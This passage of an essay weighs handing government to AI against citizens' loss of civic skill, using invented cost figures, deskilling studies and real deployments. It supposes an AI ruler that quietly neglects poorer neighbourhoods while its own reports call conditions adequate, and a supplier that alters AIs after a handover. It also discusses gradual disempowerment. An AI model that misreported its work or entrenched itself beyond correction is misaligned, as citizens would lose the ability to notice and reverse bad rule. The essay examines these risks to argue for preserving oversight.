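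He does not want to hand over power yet. He thinks people should first have strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly pursuing their own goals. The AIs should be excellent at moral philosophy and willing to change their minds for good reasons. They should also have proved themselves on smaller tasks, such as running companies, and have spent time advising human decision-makers. In a sequel, Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?*, he estimates about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

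Bentham's Bulldog gives political participation little weight. He thinks its value is plausibly only instrumental, and points out that nobody asks people who know nothing about cancer to vote on cancer treatments. He also expects most future minds to be digital. He argues that losing the vote would clearly be worth it if, for each human who lost it, AI rule stopped humans from neglecting billions of digital minds.

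A defender of the educative argument can agree that participation has instrumental value, since the argument rests on participation's effects on the people who take part. Those effects then belong in the calculation, but the essay hardly discusses them. The omission matters most for the suggestion by Bentham's Bulldog that an early handover should ideally be reversible through a legal process, something like a constitutional convention. A convention needs citizens with civic capacity, which the handover might destroy.

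He also argues against giving humans a veto, because an amateur who could veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would only make him play worse. He expects the partnerships between people and computers that interested Danaher to become obsolete in government, as they have in chess. This is a good argument against interfering with individual decisions, but not against the power to dismiss the decision-maker. A chess club that couldn't improve any of Carlsen's moves could still notice if he were stealing from it. Mill wanted voters to have roughly the same power to dismiss their representatives.

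Readers of the essay on Forethought's newsletter raised several objections in the comments. The most persistent critic pointed out that companies and governments can rewrite an AI in a way that nobody can rewrite a person, and that whoever controlled the ruling AIs would control every institution at once. Bentham's Bulldog replied that AIs controlled by a giant corporation would presumably not be virtuous, and so would not meet his conditions. The critic answered that a company might build virtuous AIs to win people's trust and change them after the handover. That answer seems right, because the conditions describe the AI only on the day people hand over power, and people need it to stay that way.

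Another reader thought that power over the state matters less than control over one's own life, and that people might be freer under a benevolent emperor than they are now. Someone else quoted the Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi on the marsh pheasant, which has to walk ten steps for a bite of food but prefers that to living like a king in a cage. The two comments disagree about whether civic capacity matters for a good life, and neither gives evidence. Unlike the pheasant, which knows life outside the cage, people born under AI rule would have known nothing else, so it is harder to say what they would choose.

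### Adding up the costs

Much of this debate is about the size of a few quantities, so it may help to write them down together. Let G be the gain from better decisions and D the development that people lose when they stop governing. S is the share of D that substitutes such as clubs and workplaces restore. The AI's rule has a chance p of going bad, L is the loss if nobody reverses it, and q is the chance that citizens reclaim power when it does. On this simple account, people should hand over only if

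G > (1 − S)D + pL(1 − q).

The first harm is the lost development that nothing else replaces, which matters because civic capacity is part of a good life. Civic capacity is also a safeguard, so the second harm is the expected damage from bad rule that citizens fail to stop. Sætra's reply about WeBuildAI implies that S could be close to 1. Lazar and Manuali would put S near zero for an agent that votes in someone's place. Chan doubts that D would be as large as Danaher fears. Donahue's objection fits less neatly, but one could treat a people's lost achievements as an addition to D that no club can restore.

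Suppose, with invented numbers, that G is 10, D is 8, S is 0.5, p is 0.05 and L is 200. The units have meaning only relative to one another. A 5 per cent chance is roughly what a yearly risk of one in a thousand adds up to over fifty years.

| | Development lost, (1 − S)D | Expected loss from bad rule, pL(1 − q) | Total cost | Compared with a gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens would probably reclaim power (q = 0.8) | 4 | 2 | 6 | Hand over |
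| Citizens would probably fail (q = 0.2) | 4 | 8 | 12 | Do not hand over |
| The AI's rule cannot go bad (p = 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 | Hand over |

The AI does its job equally well in the first two rows. The answer changes only because citizens have become less able to take power back. With these numbers, it changes when q falls below 0.4. Even if better clubs restored everything people had lost as individuals, so that S was 1, the expected loss of 8 in the second row would remain unless the clubs also taught people how to take back a government.

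A town that does this calculation on the day of the handover will tend to get the wrong answer, because it needs the value of q on the day the AI's rule goes bad, which could be forty years later. At the handover, q may well be 0.8, since the councillors have just stepped down and residents remember how hearings work. If the AI's rule is equally likely to go bad early, when q is 0.8, or late, when q is 0.2, the average loss is 9 and handing over is only just worthwhile. Anyone who leaves the decline in q out of the calculation has assumed that the educative argument is false.

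The same numbers show how much risk a town can accept. Handing over makes sense if the chance of bad rule is below 15 per cent when q is 0.8, or below about 4 per cent when q is 0.2. Towns that have stayed good at governing themselves can therefore hand over most safely.

Very large stakes make the loss of citizens' development trivial, but they do not remove the risk that citizens will be unable to stop bad rule. If Bentham's Bulldog is right that the gains are enormous, and G and L are both a thousand times larger, the lost development is still worth only 4, against a gain of 10,000. With q at 0.2, the expected loss is 8,000, so people should hand over power. If the chance of bad rule is 10 per cent instead of 5, the expected loss rises to 16,000 and they should not, though raising q to 0.8 would cut it to 4,000. When the whole future is at stake, the case for keeping citizens capable therefore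 rests almost entirely on their ability to stop a disaster, rather than on their having richer lives.

The formula leaves out a good deal, including the harm done during the years of bad rule before citizens reclaim power. Human governments also go bad, sometimes terribly, so G has to include the disasters that an AI would prevent. p may also depend on q, since a supplier who knows that nobody can check the system has less reason to keep it trustworthy.

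### If the ruler never made a mistake

Mill's good despot corresponds to the last row of the table. If the ruler can't go wrong, p is zero and it makes no difference whether citizens could take power back. Only the good-life reason is then left to support the educative argument. With these numbers the argument fails, because the gain of 10 is larger than the loss of 4. It would succeed only if D were above 20, or above 10 if nothing else restored any of what people had lost.

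The educative argument still has force if the AI ruler is infallible, but it isn't enough to rule out such a ruler. That depends on how much people's development is worth compared with what the ruler can do for them. If the AI only smoothed the roads, the development might well be worth more. If it cured most diseases, people who still wanted a quarrelsome council for the sake of its lessons would struggle to justify that to the sick.

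However, nobody will be able to know that p is zero. The society in Sætra's story has found no major errors so far, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if the AI sets a hundred budgets without a serious failure, we still couldn't rule out a failure rate of nearly 3 per cent at the usual level of confidence. Tests would provide even less evidence of what happens if somebody tampers with the system or the supplier replaces it. Mill granted that his despot was perfect but still warned about the next emperor. Sætra accepts something similar, since he makes his defence conditional on human control and a means of backup, both of which need people who know enough to use them.

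The idea of an infallible ruler who makes people worse is also odd, because a ruler who always made the best decisions would take into account how its rule affected a town's residents. If governing developed them enough to be worth some bad budgets, it would return control of the budget to them. Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar point about disenfranchisement, arguing that AIs with better moral judgment than ours would notice if it was wrong and make allowance for it. But this only works if the AI is right about how much human development matters, which is one of the hardest things to test. A town can check whether its reserves are full, but it has no comparable way to check whether the AI has correctly judged what residents lose by not governing.

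### Putting a price on development

Many people will object that D cannot be given a value, partly because researchers have hardly managed to measure judgment or public spirit, let alone compare them with benefits such as a smoother road.

The town can manage that difficulty by asking how large D would have to be to change its decision, with the other numbers unchanged. If citizens could probably reclaim power, the town should refuse to hand it over only if D is above 16. If they would probably fail, it should refuse if D is above 4. A town that can't say whether its residents' development is worth 6 or 12 should therefore hand over power in the first case and refuse in the second. It needs a precise figure only when D is close to the threshold.

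Others make the stronger claim that no improvement in government could make up for the loss. Lazar and Manuali do not go that far, but they treat participation as good in itself, and someone who agreed with them might say that asking what it is worth in roads is like asking what a friendship is worth in dollars. Yet people who would never sell a friendship still take jobs in other cities and see their friends less. Towns also give up some participation for other things when they elect seven councillors instead of holding a meeting for everyone, or cancel a hearing because of snow, even if nobody states how much that participation was worth.

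A more moderate version of the view seems easier to defend. A town might refuse to let civic capacity fall below some minimum, whatever it gained in return, but accept trade-offs above it. The town would have to set that minimum, for example by requiring that a few hundred residents always be able to read and challenge the budget. Similar rules are common elsewhere. Hospitals routinely weigh costs against benefits, but they do not let a surgeon operate if her practice has fallen below a certain standard, even if retraining her would cost more than it seemed to save.

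It also matters who judges the value of what is lost, and when. Mill thought that to tell which of two pleasures is better, we should ask people who know both. On the day of the handover, the former councillors know what governing is like and can guess what it will be like to stop. Their grandchildren will have known only the AI's budgets, and if they say they don't miss the hearings, they may be contented or may not know what the hearings were for. The councillors are not neutral witnesses, since people tend to overrate the importance of their own work. But only they, perhaps seven people in a town of 20,000, can compare the two from experience.

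## What relying on AI does to skill and political judgment

The councillors would probably still remember governing after they had lost the ability to do it. People learn a skill by practising it and finding out how well they did. A councillor who sets aside too little for clearing snow runs out of money in February, and the next year she sets aside more. Once an AI writes the budget, she no longer makes the estimate, so she can't learn from getting it wrong. She can still read the finished budget, but people learn much less from watching than from doing.

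In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation can leave people least prepared when they are most needed. The operators of an automated plant take over only when something has gone wrong, so the work is harder than usual, and they have had less practice than operators who ran the plant by hand every day. If the town's AI wrote the budget well for ten years and then failed, residents would have to write one during a crisis and without recent practice.

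Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a machine or another person takes over the task. It can happen only to people who had the ability, whereas residents who grow up after AI takes over government never acquire it. Relearning a skill is usually quicker than learning it for the first time. A review of skill-retention studies by Winfred Arthur and colleagues (1998) found that skills decline more the longer people go without using them, but less if people kept practising well after they could do the task correctly. A councillor who has worked on twenty budgets might keep much of her ability for years. Studies of experienced workers are therefore the better guide to the first years after AI takes over, and studies of beginners are the better guide to what happens a generation later.

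### Doctors working without the AI

The best evidence on experienced workers comes from colonoscopy. A doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025). They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 procedures after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later procedures.

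Nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random, so something else may have changed. Younger patients have fewer adenomas, for instance, and the doctors may have reserved the AI for patients who seemed more likely to have them.

A Norwegian trial has since failed to find the effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It counted growths of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not they were adenomas. The six experienced doctors found at least one in 28.3 per cent of colonoscopies before using the AI and in 27.2 per cent after they stopped, a difference that chance could easily explain. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the AI and slipped to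 36.3 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the last figure was not clearly better than the first, so these doctors had not learned much from using the AI.

Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain why the two studies disagree. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other patients when Budzyń measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so deskilling may occur but wear off. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI, since they found no more growths with it than without it. The results also conflict less than they seem to, because a modest fall in detection would fit both. Allowing for chance, the Polish doctors' odds of finding an adenoma fell by between 11 and 47 per cent, while the experienced Norwegians' odds of finding a growth could have fallen by up to 24 per cent or risen by up to 12 per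 cent.

The town would benefit if the loss wore off, but residents who took back their government would have only one budget a year to practice on. The experienced Norwegian doctors had many more chances, since each saw about 170 ordinary patients while getting used to working alone again.

### Beginners who let the AI do it

Beginners seem to have more to lose. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students practising mathematics in Turkey. Some used a version of GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and others used a tutor version designed to protect learning, for example by giving hints instead of answers. During practice, grades were 48 per cent higher with the ordinary version than without AI, and 127 per cent higher with the tutor. When the AI was taken away, students who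 had used the ordinary version got grades 17 per cent lower than students who had never had AI.

The tutor version largely avoided this harm, but students who had more than doubled their practice grades with it apparently ended up about level with students who had practised alone. A resident who discusses the budget fluently with an AI's help may likewise have learned very little about it.

Experienced adults can have the same problem when they start something new. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a software library they had never used, and gave half of them an AI assistant. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored about 4 points lower and had not completed the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, which is also the main job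 left for people who oversee an AI. This was probably because the programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them.

Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write all their code averaged 39 per cent. Seven who asked it only about concepts and sorted out their own mistakes averaged 65 per cent. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it about how the code worked averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the programmers who scored higher may simply have been more curious.

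Shen and Tamkin also had trouble getting participants to work without AI. In their first pilot study, 35 per cent of those who were supposed to work without it used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. A town that asked its councillors to practise without AI could expect similar cheating.

The largest of these studies, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), tested whether people also become less willing to try. It recruited 1,222 Americans for three short experiments. In the biggest, participants worked through 11 fraction problems and then did three more alone. About half the participants had an AI for the first 11 that already had the answers. The AI group solved 71 per cent of the last three problems and the others solved 77 per cent. The gap was wider in a smaller experiment on reading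 comprehension, where the AI group got 76 per cent right and the others 89 per cent. The AI group also skipped 8 per cent of the reading questions, compared with 1 per cent for the others. In the fractions experiment, the difference in skipping was small enough that it could be due to chance.

Adults do not forget fractions in ten minutes, but the AI users had missed 11 problems' worth of practice, and Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers also make ordinary effort feel slower and harder. Everyone got the same payment however many problems they solved, so they had little reason to persist. If Schumpeter was right about voters, they often have little reason to persist either.

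None of these studies followed anyone for more than a few years, and most lasted less than a day. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that companies' data on AI use cover millions of people but record how well they use the skills they have, not whether they are forming new ones. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale, and the evidence would not support that claim.

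### Asking a chatbot how to vote

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) interviewed a voter named Hain who had let a chatbot replace the research he used to do before elections. He said he had neither the time nor the desire to do that research again, and added, "I actually respect its intelligence, I guess." He then recommended the method on TikTok. Unlike someone who never read about candidates, Hain has given up practice he used to get.

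*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 89.5 per cent of users' messages in political conversations were for practical tasks: finding information, writing and dealing with documents. Someone who gets help with a benefits form has not handed any political judgment to the AI, and may learn how the benefits office works.

Chatbots also seem to inform people about as well as search engines do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, surveyed voters just after Britain's 2024 general election and estimated that up to 13 per cent of those eligible had used chatbots to research political questions relevant to their vote. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports the institute's first experiment, in which 1,147 people researched topics such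 as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or a search engine. In both groups, belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell, by less than a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale. The chatbot users finished about two minutes sooner.

This is reassuring about facts, but it is not evidence about judgment, since a person can believe every true statement about immigration and still be unable to decide how much immigration she wants. The institute's researchers also found that telling the chatbot to be persuasive or to flatter users made no difference in their experiment. But the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes a later study with nearly 77,000 participants in which chatbots swayed political attitudes.

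Chatbots do worse on the rules for voting, which change often and differ from place to place. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), written for the American broadcaster NPR, covers a test of seven chatbots. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong about one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten, though their makers disputed parts of the findings. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) examined a different task and found that chatbots debunked false stories roughly three-quarters of the time.

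Reliable AI systems may erode the habit of checking faster than unreliable ones. People have a reason to check an adviser that is wrong one time in seven. If chatbots were right 999 times in a thousand, checking their answers would feel like a waste of time, and hardly anyone would be in practice when a wrong one came. The mayor of Palm Coast spotted the duplicate stormwater fee in his AI-generated plan, but he might have missed it after ten years of faultless plans.

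### Handing over values

Some people ask a chatbot what they ought to want. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, which makes Claude, used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that might distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgment with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 5 per cent of conversations about society and culture, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development. Users rated the risky conversations higher than average, so training models to please users may make the problem worse.

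The study had data only on single conversations, so it does not show what happened to anyone's judgment over time. It detected no user who had adopted a value judgment that was not their own, but such a person would be unlikely to notice the change, let alone tell the chatbot about it.

Sharma and colleagues connect their findings to gradual disempowerment, the worry that people will lose influence over institutions as AI does more of the work in them. They think deskilling disempowers a person only if she needs the lost skill to see the world accurately, to judge by her own values or to act on them. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars, for example, has lost nothing important if she has GPS.

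Reading a budget is a borderline case. A resident who can't read a budget can still want a good library, but she won't find out that the town cut the library's hours to pay for something she cares about less unless someone she trusts tells her. If the AI tells her whenever such a choice matters to her, she may have lost no more than the person with GPS. But she then depends on the AI to remain honest, and she can't check for herself whether it does.

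### Tools that teach and tools that take over

An AI system can do a person's thinking for her or get her to do more of it. The two tutors in Turkey ran on the same underlying model and differed mainly in what they left for the student to do.

The same is true of AI that helps people to discuss politics. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, describes how it works. Members of a small group each write down their view on a question. The AI drafts statements that the whole group might endorse, the members rank them and criticise the top-ranked one, and the AI revises it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups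 ended up less divided.

That is an achievement if the aim is agreement. As education, it leaves out a good deal, because the AI finds the words an opponent could accept, and finding them may be the most instructive part of a negotiation. Members also don't need to talk to each other, whereas the participants in America in One Room did. Tessler and colleagues did not test whether using the machine made people better at compromising without it.

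*AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023) describes an AI tool that suggested other ways to phrase messages before people sent them in online arguments. Participants could accept a suggestion, edit their own words or ignore the advice. The conversations went better, and they became more committed to treating political opponents fairly. People might come to need the suggestions less if they think about why the wording is kinder, but probably not if they accept every one.

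AI might also reach people whom ordinary politics puts off. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a chatbot version of a voting advice application, a tool that helps voters compare their own views with the parties'. When asked if they now understood the political landscape better, users gave a typical score of 5 out of 7. People with fairly low political efficacy were more likely than the most confident people to report learning a lot. But daily chatbot users were also more than twice as likely to report this as people who rarely used chatbots, so the scores may partly reflect how much people like chatbots.

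| What the AI does | What it leaves to the person | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gives answers on request | Copying them | Grades 17 per cent lower once the AI was gone (Bastani and colleagues) |
| Gives hints | Working out the answer | Most of that harm disappeared (Bastani and colleagues) |
| Explains concepts | Writing and correcting the code | Quiz average of 65 per cent, against 39 for people who left all the code to the AI (Shen and Tamkin) |
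| Supplies political facts | Asking questions and weighing the answers | About the same gain in knowledge as from web search (Luettgau and colleagues) |
| Suggests kinder wording | Deciding what to send | Better conversations (*AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics*) |
| Drafts a group's statement | Giving and criticising opinions | Less division, with no test of skill (Tessler and colleagues) |

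The town could apply this by having a few dozen residents draft a budget each year before they see the AI's version. The AI would then ask them questions, such as how they would handle a hard winter, instead of correcting the figures itself. This would take many evenings, and some residents would surely look at the AI's budget first.

Residents would also need a reason to learn. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) studied how people learn about politics from chatbots, and found that the learners' engagement and political efficacy mattered more than the chatbot's explanations. If that is right, even an excellent AI tutor may teach less in a town where residents correctly believe they have no influence, as Mill would have expected.

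### Moral skill and capacity dissolution

In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor extends the idea of deskilling from crafts to character. She follows Aristotle in thinking that people learn to act well by repeatedly facing situations that call for honesty or courage, until they reliably notice what each one requires. If machines handle those situations instead, people may never develop the skill. Care is one of her examples. A son who washes and feeds his father has to learn patience and how to tell when his father is embarrassed, but he might learn neither if a robot did the work. Vallor thinks technology could also improve moral skill, depending on how people use it. A robot that did only the lifting might leave a tired carer with more patience.

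Vallor's argument is close to Mill's case for parish office, and both lack evidence on the same point. None of the trials with doctors, students or programmers measured whether anyone had become less considerate.

A newer argument concerns institutions as well as individuals. In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) imagines AI that carries out every task perfectly and asks what people would still need to learn. Yao lists five capacities: setting goals, giving reasons, contesting decisions, refusing or revising a system, and taking part in shared practices. Yao calls their erosion "capacity dissolution", in which people can no longer explain, challenge or repair what an AI does in their name. It differs from deskilling, in which someone can no longer do a task alone, and can occur even if a few specialists still have all their skills.

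Suppose a benefits office uses an AI that is nearly always right, but keeps its expert staff and lets claimants appeal. After some years, claimants no longer know what would count as a good objection, and caseworkers can't explain the reasons for the rules. The appeals form is still on the website, but almost nobody can use it to change anything. The office may not notice, because its decisions are faster and its letters clearer than before.

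Yao also thinks that keeping a few experts is not enough, because the people a decision affects need a usable way to get reasons and remedies. By this standard, the town would have to do more than keep a few hundred people who can read the budget. Those few hundred might catch a missing million dollars but overlook a bus route that only one neighbourhood uses.

Yao's argument has two weaknesses. Yao stipulates that the AI has no authority to choose purposes, which almost guarantees the conclusion that people must stay able to choose them. The town's AI already chooses between library hours and road repairs, and anyone who thinks it chooses well will reject the stipulation. The word "dissolution" also implies that people had these capacities to begin with. Only a few dozen residents came to the old hearings, and most of the others could probably never have challenged a budget. An AI that patiently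 explained the accounts might give some of them that ability, and Yao accepts that AI can help people this way.

### From colonoscopies to budgets

The results from medicine and coding probably apply best to the technical side of civic capacity. Checking a budget for omissions is much like looking for errors in someone else's code, which was the task that programmers who had used AI help did worst on. Residents who never draft a budget may well be bad at spotting a flawed one.

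Most citizens, however, have less skill to lose. A busy endoscopist does hundreds of colonoscopies a year, and a laboratory can confirm what she found, whereas a voter makes a choice every year or two and seldom finds out whether it was a good one. If practice with feedback builds skill, ordinary voting shouldn't build much, which is consistent with the small effects in the experiments on participation. The comparison with doctors applies much better to the seven councillors and the regulars at the hearings.

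The town's AI also takes over far more of the work than the AI in the clinics did. The Polish doctors still held the instrument and looked at the screen during every examination, and the AI only pointed out places to check. If their skill really fell by a fifth within three months of working this way, councillors who had stopped budgeting altogether might lose more.

The trials are least useful for judging public spirit and organising skill. Doctors look for adenomas because it is their job, but citizens have to want to take part in politics. The experiments by Liu and colleagues come closest to testing that motivation, though their evidence about giving up is weaker than their evidence about wrong answers. Experiments on getting help with fractions also provide little evidence about whether someone could still bring thirty neighbours to a hearing.

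A town could run a more direct test cheaply. It could pick residents by lot and have some draft a budget alone, some with hints from an AI, and some by editing an AI's draft. Six months later, it would give them all a new budget with a few planted mistakes, such as a stormwater fee listed as new that the town already charges, and count how many each group found.

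## Handing government decisions to AI and taking them back

By December 2026 no government had publicly given an AI as much power as the invented town did. Governments have mostly let AI give advice, which ministers can ignore. Some officials let AI draft rules or budgets and then approve the draft, as in Kingsland. Governments let software make some binding decisions, mostly small ones that come up thousands of times a year.

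### How much governments have handed over

The United Arab Emirates has given AI an unusually formal advisory role in government. *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (The National, 2025) reported that a National Artificial Intelligence System would join the cabinet as an adviser in January 2026. The system is also a non-voting member of the boards of federal bodies and government companies, according to *The UAE has much to gain from an AI-enabled government adviser* (The National, 2025). In September 2026 the cabinet launched an AI Advisor made up of 32 specialised programs. According to the technology site tbreak (2026), these programs estimate the effects of proposed policies, recommend what to do and track how ministries carry out the decision.

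AI drafts laws there too. Middle East AI News credits an earlier Emirati project with making the process up to 70 per cent faster. A minister still has to approve the result, but may have little left to decide if AI supplies the draft, the impact assessment and the recommendation. Ministers may therefore lose some practice in making political decisions, but Emirati citizens lose hardly any, since they never elected the cabinet.

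Albania promised to go much further. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, made an AI avatar called Diella a minister and said that decisions on public tenders would pass "into the hands of Diella" (IntelliNews, *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*). In its first speech to parliament that month, the avatar described its role more modestly, saying it was "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Semini 2025, *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*).

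Diella is Albania's AI minister in name, but human officials are still in charge of the contracts, and there is no public sign that Diella has decided a tender. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told DW that he had seen no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker. In August 2026 the government had yet to explain fully how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). On 10 November, Rama told a forum in Paris that he wanted AI to handle public procurement entirely, 24 Orë reported in *IA do të jetë ndryshim loje”, Rama nga Parisi* (2026). A week later he presented a new purchasing system in which technology would support every step but people would still make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Kokonozi (2026) reported in *Prokurimet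 publike me asistent të ri virtual* that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella.

Less famous software already has more power. German law has let tax offices issue fully automated assessments since 2017, and a taxpayer who does nothing has to pay the assessed amount. In the Netherlands, the tax office used a program to pick out childcare benefit claims that looked like fraud. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* reports that the authorities wrongly accused 26,000 families and forced them to repay their benefits. The program was only part of the cause, because officials made the final decisions and applied very harsh rules. But it did not show them why it had flagged a family, which made its results hard to question.

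The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, focused mainly on AI that helps governments consult the public, for instance by sorting thousands of comments. Of the 50 cases it analysed, 32 were pilots or one-off projects, and most were local. These projects are meant to get more people involved, but the OECD also warns that governments may think they can simulate citizens instead of asking them. Even if a simulation accurately predicted what residents would have said at a council hearing, the residents would learn nothing from being simulated.

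### Whether people would prefer an AI

Many people tell pollsters they like the idea of AI in government. In 2021 researchers at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm. Among Europeans, 51 per cent were in favour. Support reached 66 per cent in Spain, but 69 per cent of people in Britain were against. Younger Europeans were more supportive than those over 55. In 2025, surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, found that people around the world tended to trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives.

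The 2021 answers predate ChatGPT, and some respondents were probably expressing disgust with politicians more than confidence in software. Giving AI a few seats is also a much smaller step than giving it a government, and someone may trust a chatbot to explain a tax form without wanting it to set tax rates. Still, the polls make it hard to assume that people would accept AI rule only reluctantly. People who were glad to see their town council go may be slow to suspect the AI that replaced it.

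### Five steps to taking it back

Suppose the supplier updates the town's AI in its eighth year, and the new version starts postponing repairs to the water pipes on the north side, where houses are cheap. To take back control of the budget, residents must notice that something is wrong, assess the problem without the system's help, agree with one another, use a legal power to stop the system, and then run the service themselves.

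Noticing requires some knowledge of what the town normally spends and enough political efficacy to think a complaint is worth making. Both fade when nobody goes to hearings. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground and a machine supplies everything they need. When its music and bathwater go bad, they complain at first, then get used to it. The north side might get used to brown water in the same way, especially if the town's annual report, which the AI also writes, describes the pipes as adequate.

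Dutch parents noticed at once that they had lost their benefits, but each family could assume its own case was a mistake. The lawyer Eva González Pérez saw a pattern because many parents who used the same childcare agency were in trouble at the same time. An AI that handled each resident's complaint privately would make such patterns harder to see.

Residents then have to decide whether the postponed repairs are a fault or a defensible choice. The AI will give reasons, perhaps good ones, since every town postpones some repairs. The coding experiment suggests that residents who no longer make such choices will tend to be bad at judging them. They could ask a different AI, but they would still need to decide which one to believe.

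Reaching agreement takes public spirit and organising skill. Only the north side has brown water, and the south side has lower taxes because of it. Someone has to win over the people who benefit and convince the rest that enough of their neighbours will turn up. Clubs can preserve some of this skill. But a clever system could also weaken a campaign as a side effect of fixing the pipes of whoever complained loudest, because the people best able to organise the others would then have no reason to do so.

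A legal power is useful only if somebody knows that it exists, knows how to use it and expects others to obey. A power can become unusable through disuse even while it remains law. British monarchs may formally refuse to approve a law, but none has done so since 1708, and one who tried now would cause a constitutional crisis. Similarly, if a town's charter allows a vote to suspend its AI and nobody has called one for thirty years, officials may treat the first attempt as reckless. The town's contract with its AI supplier may also be an obstacle. The OECD points out that public bodies without technical skills often buy AI from outside suppliers and become locked in to them.

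Running the service afterwards requires technical knowledge and staff. Governments that take back an outsourced service usually hire some of the people who were providing it. When Paris took its water supply back from two private companies in 2010, many of the companies' workers moved to the city's new operator. A town that had been relying on an AI would have no such workers to hire. It might switch to another supplier's AI instead, which would make this step much easier, but someone would have to check that the new system was better, and the town would need a budget in the meantime.

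A failure at any of these five steps leaves the AI in charge. If residents have a 90 per cent chance of managing each step, and the chances are independent, they have a 59 per cent chance of managing all five. If the chance at each step is 80 per cent, the overall chance falls to 33 per cent. With the invented numbers used earlier, handing decisions to the AI stopped being worthwhile when the chance of reclaiming them fell below 40 per cent, so a drop from 90 to 80 per cent at each step would change the town's decision.

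Improving the weakest step also raises the overall chance the most. If the chance is 90 per cent at each of four steps and 20 per cent at the fifth, the overall chance is 13 per cent. Doubling the weakest chance to 40 per cent doubles the total, whereas making one of the others certain adds less than two points. This calculation treats the chances as independent, but they are not. A burst main that floods the high street would be easy to notice and would unite people, so the danger is greatest with slow faults that hurt a minority.

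### Enfeeblement and gradual disempowerment

The computer scientist Stuart Russell took up Forster's story in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he worried that relying on machines would enfeeble people. He estimated that humanity has spent about a trillion person-years teaching and learning, because until now knowledge has survived only if each generation passed it on. If machines can store and use that knowledge, people have less reason to spend years acquiring it. In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika listed enfeeblement among the ways AI might threaten humanity's future. They described organisations handing control to AI to keep up with competitors, after which people displaced from an industry would find it hard to get back in.

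Enfeeblement is Mill's worry about passive subjects extended to nearly all skilled activity. It affects all five steps, but the worry rests on the assumption that people could still take power back if they were capable enough.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, questions that assumption. It observes that governments, economies and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they could not run without them. A state needs its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars. A ruler who treats them too badly may face a strike, or soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI does the work, funds the state through the profits it generates and protects the ruler, the ruler no longer has that reason to treat citizens well.

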